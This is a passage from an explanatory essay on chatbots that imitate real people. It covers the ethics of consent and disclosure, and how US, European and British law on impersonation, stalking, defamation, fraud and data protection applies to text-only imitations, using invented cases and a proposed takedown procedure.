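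Scott Claessens, a researcher at the University of Bristol, says that others see people who use AI as lazier, less competent and less trustworthy, even when they are open about it. This gives users a motive to hide their use of AI and may explain why good intentions are not enough to ensure disclosure. It also suggests that recipients care about more than accurate wording, and Claessens thinks they want a sign that the other person has made an effort.

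The Personal Imitation Game also deceived the author's friends, but only for one session, on a trivial topic and with an ethics board's approval. Wellyanto and colleagues say that real systems should generally disclose that an AI is involved and obtain consent, with exceptions only for narrow, low-stakes cases. A chatbot that confirms a room booking as Ruth might qualify as an exception, but one that comforts Lena would not.

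### Copies with a good case

People who make chatbot copies of themselves avoid the main objection to being imitated, because they decide what goes into the profile and when to stop. Zoom has announced plans for digital clones that attend meetings for their owners, and *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) proposes a framework for designing therapeutic chatbots that imitate their own users. If a user talks only to a copy of herself, nobody is deceived, although her memories will still include other people. Any risk of dependence or distress is then mainly a matter of safety rather than consent.

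Satire can't depend on its target's permission, but this is a weaker defence for imitating private individuals, who have no public power to mock, and it does not cover humiliating a classmate. Fiction has a broader claim to do without consent. Novelists have always borrowed from people they know, usually changing the name and enough details to protect them, and readers understand that the dialogue is invented. A chatbot character made this way deserves the same freedom, but one with Ruth's real name and employer does not look much like fiction to someone who comes across it.

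Rehearsing a difficult conversation is the strongest example of a useful imitation made without the target's consent. Someone preparing to confront a bullying manager, or to tell a parent that they are leaving a religion, could hardly ask that person for permission. A counsellor might play the same part in a role-play, and nobody would call that a violation. The chatbot needs only a rough description of the person, so the user can rehearse without sharing any private messages. The main weakness is that models tend to make people more agreeable than they are, so a user who has practised on a patient imitation may be unprepared for the real manager.

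### Who can agree for the dead

CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* reported in July 2026 that companies now use emails, photographs and voice recordings to make chatbots of people who have died. The mourners in the Colorado study who preferred a first-person chatbot had a serious reason for their preference. Because the dead can't suffer embarrassment or lose a job, some philosophers conclude that only the living have interests at stake. Others hold that people's wishes keep some authority after death, which is why families feel bound by a deathbed promise even when breaking it would upset nobody.

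The best evidence that a dead person consented to being imitated is what they said while alive, especially if they knew what kind of chatbot it would be and who would use it. Permission to keep someone's letters does not include permission to generate new ones. This distinction is particularly important for historical witnesses, such as the Holocaust survivors whose testimony *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* discusses, because people could mistake an invented sentence in a survivor's voice for evidence.

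Someone the dead person chose to manage their affairs can also claim some authority, provided they try to decide as the dead person would have. Close relatives usually have a different claim, based on their grief and their knowledge of the person. That seems enough to justify a private conversation with a chatbot, but it doesn't obviously allow one child to publish a chatbot of their mother when another child wants her left in peace. A stranger has neither claim, which is one reason Drew Crecente's objection to the chatbot of his daughter was so compelling.

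However, relatives are not always suitable decision-makers. Olteanu and colleagues mention AI recreations of dead or missing children narrating their own abuse, including one who died at 17 months. A child that young could not have consented, and in some abuse cases a surviving relative may be among those responsible.

People who wrote to the dead person are often still alive and can object to a chatbot repeating what they said. A widow may have good reason to believe that her husband would have wanted her to hear from "him" again. But the emails she gives the chatbot may contain not only his dry jokes about the neighbours but also what his brother told him about a failing marriage.

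## What the law covers when the imitation is text

Few statutes mention written imitation, but many older ones cover it because they forbid a type of harm or deception whatever the medium. Most of the newer ones respond to deepfakes and define what they forbid as an image, a video or a voice, so they do not apply to a chatbot that imitates someone only in text. The brother whose confidences end up in a widow's chatbot may feel betrayed, but he would struggle to name a law that she has broken.

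### Stalking and online impersonation

US prosecutors charged Florence under the federal cyberstalking statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2261A. The offender must intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to watch them for one of those purposes. The offender must also use the mail, an online service or something similar to engage in a "course of conduct", which federal law defines as a pattern of two or more acts. That conduct must put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or it must cause, or be expected to cause, substantial emotional distress.

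None of these elements requires a face or a voice. Because the law covers conduct expected to cause distress, a prosecutor need not prove that the target had found the chatbot and suffered. The maximum sentence is five years if nobody is physically hurt, and generally five years more if the victim is under 18.

Florence's conviction shows that prosecutors will include chatbots in a stalking case, but not that a chatbot alone would be enough to convict. He had also harassed his victims in other ways, and he pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide how the statute applies to a program that answers by itself. One open question is whether someone who sets up a single chatbot that gives out an address in 50 conversations has committed one act or many.

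State laws on online impersonation apply more directly. California's *SB 1411* (2010) made it a crime to impersonate a real person online without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The penalty is up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, and anyone who suffers a loss can sue. Impersonation through text alone is enough, and The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes a case in which violating this law appears to be the main charge, over Facebook posts that put violent threats under another user's name.

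But the impersonation has to be "credible", meaning that someone did believe, or reasonably would believe, that the defendant was the person impersonated. Messages sent to Lena from a fake account in Ruth's name easily pass that test. A character on a companion site may not, since users know that a program is answering. A prosecutor could argue that users still mistook the defendant for Ruth because they thought she had created the character. If that argument fails, the chatbot could endanger Ruth and still not count as a credible impersonation.

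Texas has a broader offence. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the prosecution of the offense of online impersonation* covers anyone who uses another person's "name or persona" without consent to create a web page or post messages, with intent to harm, defraud, intimidate or threaten. The offence does not require readers to believe the impersonation, so a character labelled as an imitation could qualify. A Texas defence lawyer, writing for Bennett & Bennett (2018), objected that "harm" includes any disadvantage and that creating such a page is a felony. A reader of the post asked whether a parody Twitter account would count. Victims could sue under California's law, but not under the Texas offence or New York's impersonation offence, according to Inside Privacy's *California's Online Impersonation Law Comes Into Effect*.

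The newest of these laws, the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 8* (2026), took effect on 1 October 2026. It forbids anyone with fraudulent intent from using "artificial intelligence or a deepfake representation" to harm someone by impersonating them or another person. It defines deepfakes as only pictures and recordings, but it lists artificial intelligence separately, so it appears to cover text. Harm includes serious emotional distress as well as injury and financial loss.

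In Maryland, someone who poses as Ruth in a message they type themselves, to harass her and with fraudulent intent, commits a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison. If a chatbot writes the message and it causes her serious distress, the offence is a felony with a maximum of five years, or ten if there are two or more victims. The heavier penalty is hard to justify for a single message, since Ruth suffers the same harm either way, but it makes more sense for a chatbot that can carry on hundreds of conversations. The victim can also sue and ask for an injunction.

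### Laws written for faces and voices

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act applies to "visual depictions", so it would not cover the sexual scene that Muse wrote about Vanniall. State laws usually have the same limit. Law360's *2025 State AI Laws Expand Liability, Raise Insurance Risks* (2025) describes statutes on intimate deepfakes as covering sexual images or videos of real people.

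The NO FAKES bill, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone, famous or not, a right over digital replicas of themselves. The bill defines a replica as a highly realistic representation of a person's voice or visual likeness, so a chatbot that writes exactly as Ruth does, with her name and her jokes, would not count as one.

Texas has the same gap between two of its own laws. Its 2009 impersonation offence covers written messages, but the Texas Legislature's *Liability for Online Impersonation* (2025), which lets victims sue, applies only to "visual material" on social media. If a Texan's former partner forged messages from her, prosecutors could charge him, but she could not use the new law to claim damages unless he had added a picture or video.

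Rights of publicity are older and do not always depend on a likeness. *Is This Real?* (2026), an overview by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that they protect against the unauthorised commercial use of a person's name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes. A text chatbot can use a name, and Ruth might argue that her turns of phrase identify her too. It would be harder for her to show that the use was commercial. A company that sold access to a Ruth chatbot would probably be making commercial use of her identity, but a colleague who made one to annoy her would not, although the site that hosted it might earn money from subscriptions.

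Utah has moved furthest from this model. The Utah Legislature's *Unauthorized Artificial Intelligence Impersonation Amendments* (2025) extended the state's identity law to simulated identities, but only for commercial purposes. According to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 271 (Unauthorized Artificial Intelligence Impersonation Amendments)* (2025), the law also exempts news, public affairs and artistic works. A year later, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 256* gave individuals an exclusive right, with exemptions, to consent to uses of their personal identity. It also added penalties for trafficking in tools that replicate people.

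The amended definitions in the Utah Legislature's *Title 45 Chapter 3 Section 2* list text as a form of content and do not allow anyone to infer consent from a person's failure to object. If Ruth lived in Utah, a published chatbot with her name would be much closer to what the law covers than it is in most states. It is less clear whether the law would protect her writing style without her name.

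### Fraud and the Federal Trade Commission

Pretending to be someone's friend to get money is fraud under general criminal law, whether a person or a chatbot writes the messages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also has a *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, in force since April 2024. It forbids anyone to pose as a government body, a business or an "officer" of either, if this is likely to affect a choice about goods or services.

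The definition of an officer includes ordinary employees, so using a chatbot to write to a supplier as Ruth, the firm's building manager, and give new bank details could break the rule. Using one to ask Lena for a loan as her friend Ruth would not.

In the Federal Register (2024), the FTC proposed a rule to close that gap. One new section would ban impersonating individuals in commerce, for example by messaging someone while posing as another person. The FTC based its case for the ban on complaints. Since late 2021, people who reported scammers posing as relatives or friends had typically lost between $614 and $800, depending on the quarter, and those who reported romance scams had typically lost between $1,850 and $2,400.

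These scams were already illegal, so the change would mainly affect how the FTC can seek refunds and penalties. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the FTC has usually had to win an administrative case before it can go to court for refunds. But when someone breaks a specific rule, the FTC can sue for refunds directly and also seek penalties.

The agency held a hearing on the proposal on 17 January 2025, according to *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, a timeline by the campaign group Truth in Advertising. It had not adopted the change by June 2026, when eCFR's *Title 16* (2026), the online edition of federal regulations, still showed only the original three sections. In August, the FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* (2026) listed the Impersonation Rule among its current rulemakings without describing what the agency planned to change. An expansion seems unlikely, because the FTC criticises the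 previous administration's "overactive rulemaking" in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) and promises to concentrate on enforcing existing law.

Some states have AI disclosure laws for commerce. Since September 2025, Maine has prohibited businesses from using AI in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are talking to a person, unless the business gives clear notice (Future of Privacy Forum, *Enacted AI Legislation Chart*, 2026). The law covers consumer transactions, so it doesn't protect someone who confides in a chatbot using a friend's account.

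### When the chatbot's words damage a reputation

Defamation law has always covered text. In the United States, a private individual generally has to show that someone carelessly or knowingly made a false and damaging factual claim about them to at least one other person. A chatbot can produce such a claim by falsely confessing in Ruth's name, for example, to taking bribes from contractors.

The imitation can also harm Ruth by attributing offensive opinions to her. Everything a chatbot writes as Ruth is an invented quotation, and in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) the Supreme Court recognised that an invented quotation can damage a person because readers believe the person said it.

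A defamation claim is weaker if the page says that the character is AI and its remarks are made up, because few readers would then take a confession about bribes as fact. True statements aren't defamatory, so defamation law would not apply to a chatbot that gave out Ruth's real address.

A person can also lose one type of claim and keep another. The Volokh Conspiracy reports a California dispute over a website that disparaged a lawyer. The court let part of his defamation claim proceed but rejected his claim under the state's impersonation statute. Ruth's choice between these claims would depend on whether people believed what the chatbot said about her or believed she was the one speaking.

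### Data protection in Europe and Britain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, including text, and it doesn't require proof that anyone meant harm. Ruth's name, habits and messages are all personal data. Whoever decides how to use them needs a legal basis, must keep them accurate and may have to erase them if she objects. The UK's version has the same basic principles.

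The law does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". Wellyanto and colleagues stress that this exemption leaves private use outside the regulation but does not give permission for it, and they doubt that it would cover a research project. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that the exemption does not cover personal information published online for an unlimited audience. A man who chats alone with a chatbot that imitates his former partner is therefore probably exempt, but he loses the exemption if he makes the character public.

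A user's exemption from the GDPR does not extend to the company that supplies the chatbot. According to its introduction, the regulation still applies to those who provide the means for household processing. Ruth could ask the company what data it holds about her and request that it delete that data, but she would first have to know which company to ask. Such requests are easier to fulfil with a persona prompt than with a fine-tuned model, because the profile is stored as text.

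A complaint about accuracy is less certain to succeed. If a chatbot falsely states as fact that Ruth has a criminal record, she has a strong argument. If it invents her opinion of a film in a conversation labelled as fiction, the company can reply that the text is an accurate record of a fictional conversation. The right to erasure also has an exception for freedom of expression. None of these rights covers dead people, so Drew Crecente could not have used the GDPR to get the chatbot of his daughter removed, even in Europe.

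Article 50 of the EU AI Act adds transparency duties, which took effect on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated content, including text, so that software can detect it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing more time for this marking for systems already on the market.

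These duties do not cover the most deceptive private uses. If Ruth lets a chatbot write to Lena, the provider has told Ruth that it is AI, but nobody has told Lena. The Act's duty to label deepfakes applies only to images, audio and video, and its duty to label text applies only to text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. Both duties fall on "deployers", a group that excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional capacity.

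In November 2024, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, said in an open letter that the Online Safety Act covers services where users create chatbots that mimic real or fictional people and share them with others. Under the Act, what such a chatbot writes counts as user-generated content, like a human's post. The service must assess the risk of illegal content and remove any it becomes aware of. However, an imitation can be upsetting without being illegal, and a chatbot that only its maker can use does not fit Ofcom's description because it isn't shared.

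### The user and the service

Most of these laws are aimed at the person who makes or uses the imitation. Whether the company is also liable depends on how much it contributed and what it knew.

In the United States, section 230 of a 1996 law protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. Its drafters had in mind sites that host what users write. On a chatbot site, the user writes Ruth's profile, but the model writes the replies. If the user puts Ruth's address in the profile and the chatbot repeats it, the company can argue that the information came from the user. If the model adds an invitation to visit, that invitation is harder to attribute to the user alone. The new Texas law avoids the issue by stating that it does not make online services liable for content that another person provides.

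The FTC's unadopted 2024 proposal would take a middle course by covering only those who know, or have reason to know, that someone will use their goods or services for unlawful impersonation. An earlier draft banned supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of impersonation and did not mention knowledge. Trade groups objected that it could punish phone companies and other firms that had no idea what their customers were doing. Under the 2024 test, the provider of a general assistant would usually be safe from liability. A site that advertised secret chatbot copies of people's friends would be at much greater risk, as would a host that ignored a detailed complaint.

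In cases against chatbot makers, courts have not yet decided whether the law covers imitations of private individuals in text. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Megan Garcia's claims over her son's death to proceed against Character.AI and Google, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. The case concerned harm to her son as a user of the chatbot, and the court did not decide the separate issue raised by the characters later based on him.

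Also in May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court pointed to OpenAI's warnings about errors, and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. Ruth would have a better case if a service had ignored her complaint about a specific false statement and readers had acted on that statement. As a private individual, she would also have to prove less about the company's state of mind than a public figure would.

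### Three invented cases

In the first case, Piotr asks a chatbot to answer as Ruth, laughs at the result with Grace and deletes it. In the second, a former colleague who wants to frighten Ruth publishes a chatbot character with her name. The character is labelled as AI, but it tells users her address and invites them over. In the third, a stranger has a chatbot write to Lena as Ruth and ask for £400. The table applies each rule as if it were in force where these people live.

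| Rule | Private joke | Public character that gives out an address | Request for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cyberstalking statute | No | Yes, if there is a course of conduct | Unlikely, because the aim is money |
| California impersonation law | No | Doubtful, because users know it is a chatbot | Yes |
| Texas impersonation offence | No | Probably | Yes |
| Maryland's 2026 law | No | Only with fraudulent intent | Yes, if it causes harm |
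| FTC rule as it stands | No | No | Only if "Ruth" writes as an employee |
| Defamation | Unlikely | Not for the true address, but possibly for false claims | Possibly, if Lena thinks less of Ruth |
| GDPR | Probably exempt as household use | Yes | Yes, if anyone can find the sender |

Piotr's joke is lawful nearly everywhere, which seems right. It could become unlawful if he tried to humiliate Ruth by posting the conversation as a real exchange.

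The public character is the most dangerous case, yet the US rules depend heavily on its maker's motive. If the maker had pasted in Ruth's address carelessly while making what he thought was a tribute, he would lack the intent that the stalking and impersonation laws require, even though the strangers at her door would be just as frightening. The GDPR would still apply, because publishing someone's address in this way needs a legal basis whatever the motive.

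Ordinary fraud law already covers the request for money, so no new offence is needed. The practical problem is identifying the sender and recovering the £400. The rules in the table mostly affect how severe the punishment is and who can sue.

### A takedown notice for copied people

Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a procedure that would not depend on motive. People could file "identity infringement" claims to remove unauthorised clones, much as copyright owners do under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Under that US law, an owner sends a notice identifying the material, and a service that removes it promptly is protected from liability. If the user who posted it sends a counter-notice, the service restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has gone to court. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim can be liable for damages.

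This would spare Ruth from hiring a lawyer or proving what the character's maker intended, and it would spare the service from searching millions of characters for private individuals. But the copyright procedure has a fixed work to compare with the alleged copy, while a chatbot's replies change from one conversation to the next. Because many people share a name, Ruth would have to show that the character is based on her and not on another building manager called Ruth.

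False claims are a serious risk because the service has more to lose by keeping a character than by deleting it. A mayor could get a satirical chatbot removed for two weeks before an election, even if its maker eventually won. An abusive former husband could claim that a character in his ex-wife's fiction was a copy of him. He might be partly right, and if he sincerely believed it, liability for knowingly false claims would not deter him.

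A broad right to remove imitations would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours and refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. The impersonation statutes cover only speech meant to harm or defraud someone, partly in response to this concern. A takedown law without that intent requirement would need some other limit.

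One such limit would be the type of content. A service could remove a home address or phone number within hours, without deciding whether the character is a clone, and leave the rest online while the two sides argue. Written sexual imitations of private individuals could also justify quick removal, though a novelist accused of writing one should have a chance to reply first. For other labelled characters, hearing from the maker before removal would protect speech better than removing first, as services do under the DMCA, but some cruel imitations would stay up longer.

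Utah's 2026 law offers another model, though only for defamation. A person has to notify the publisher before suing over digitally created content, and can recover only actual damages if the publisher removes the content within ten days. This gives publishers a reason to act without requiring them to delete everything someone complains about. Ten days is too long to leave a person's address up, but may be reasonable for an invented opinion.

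Each notice also covers only one copy. A service could block the same name and photograph from returning, as Drew Crecente asked Character.AI to do, but blocking the name alone would affect everyone who shares it. Notices do little about private characters and nothing about models that people run at home.
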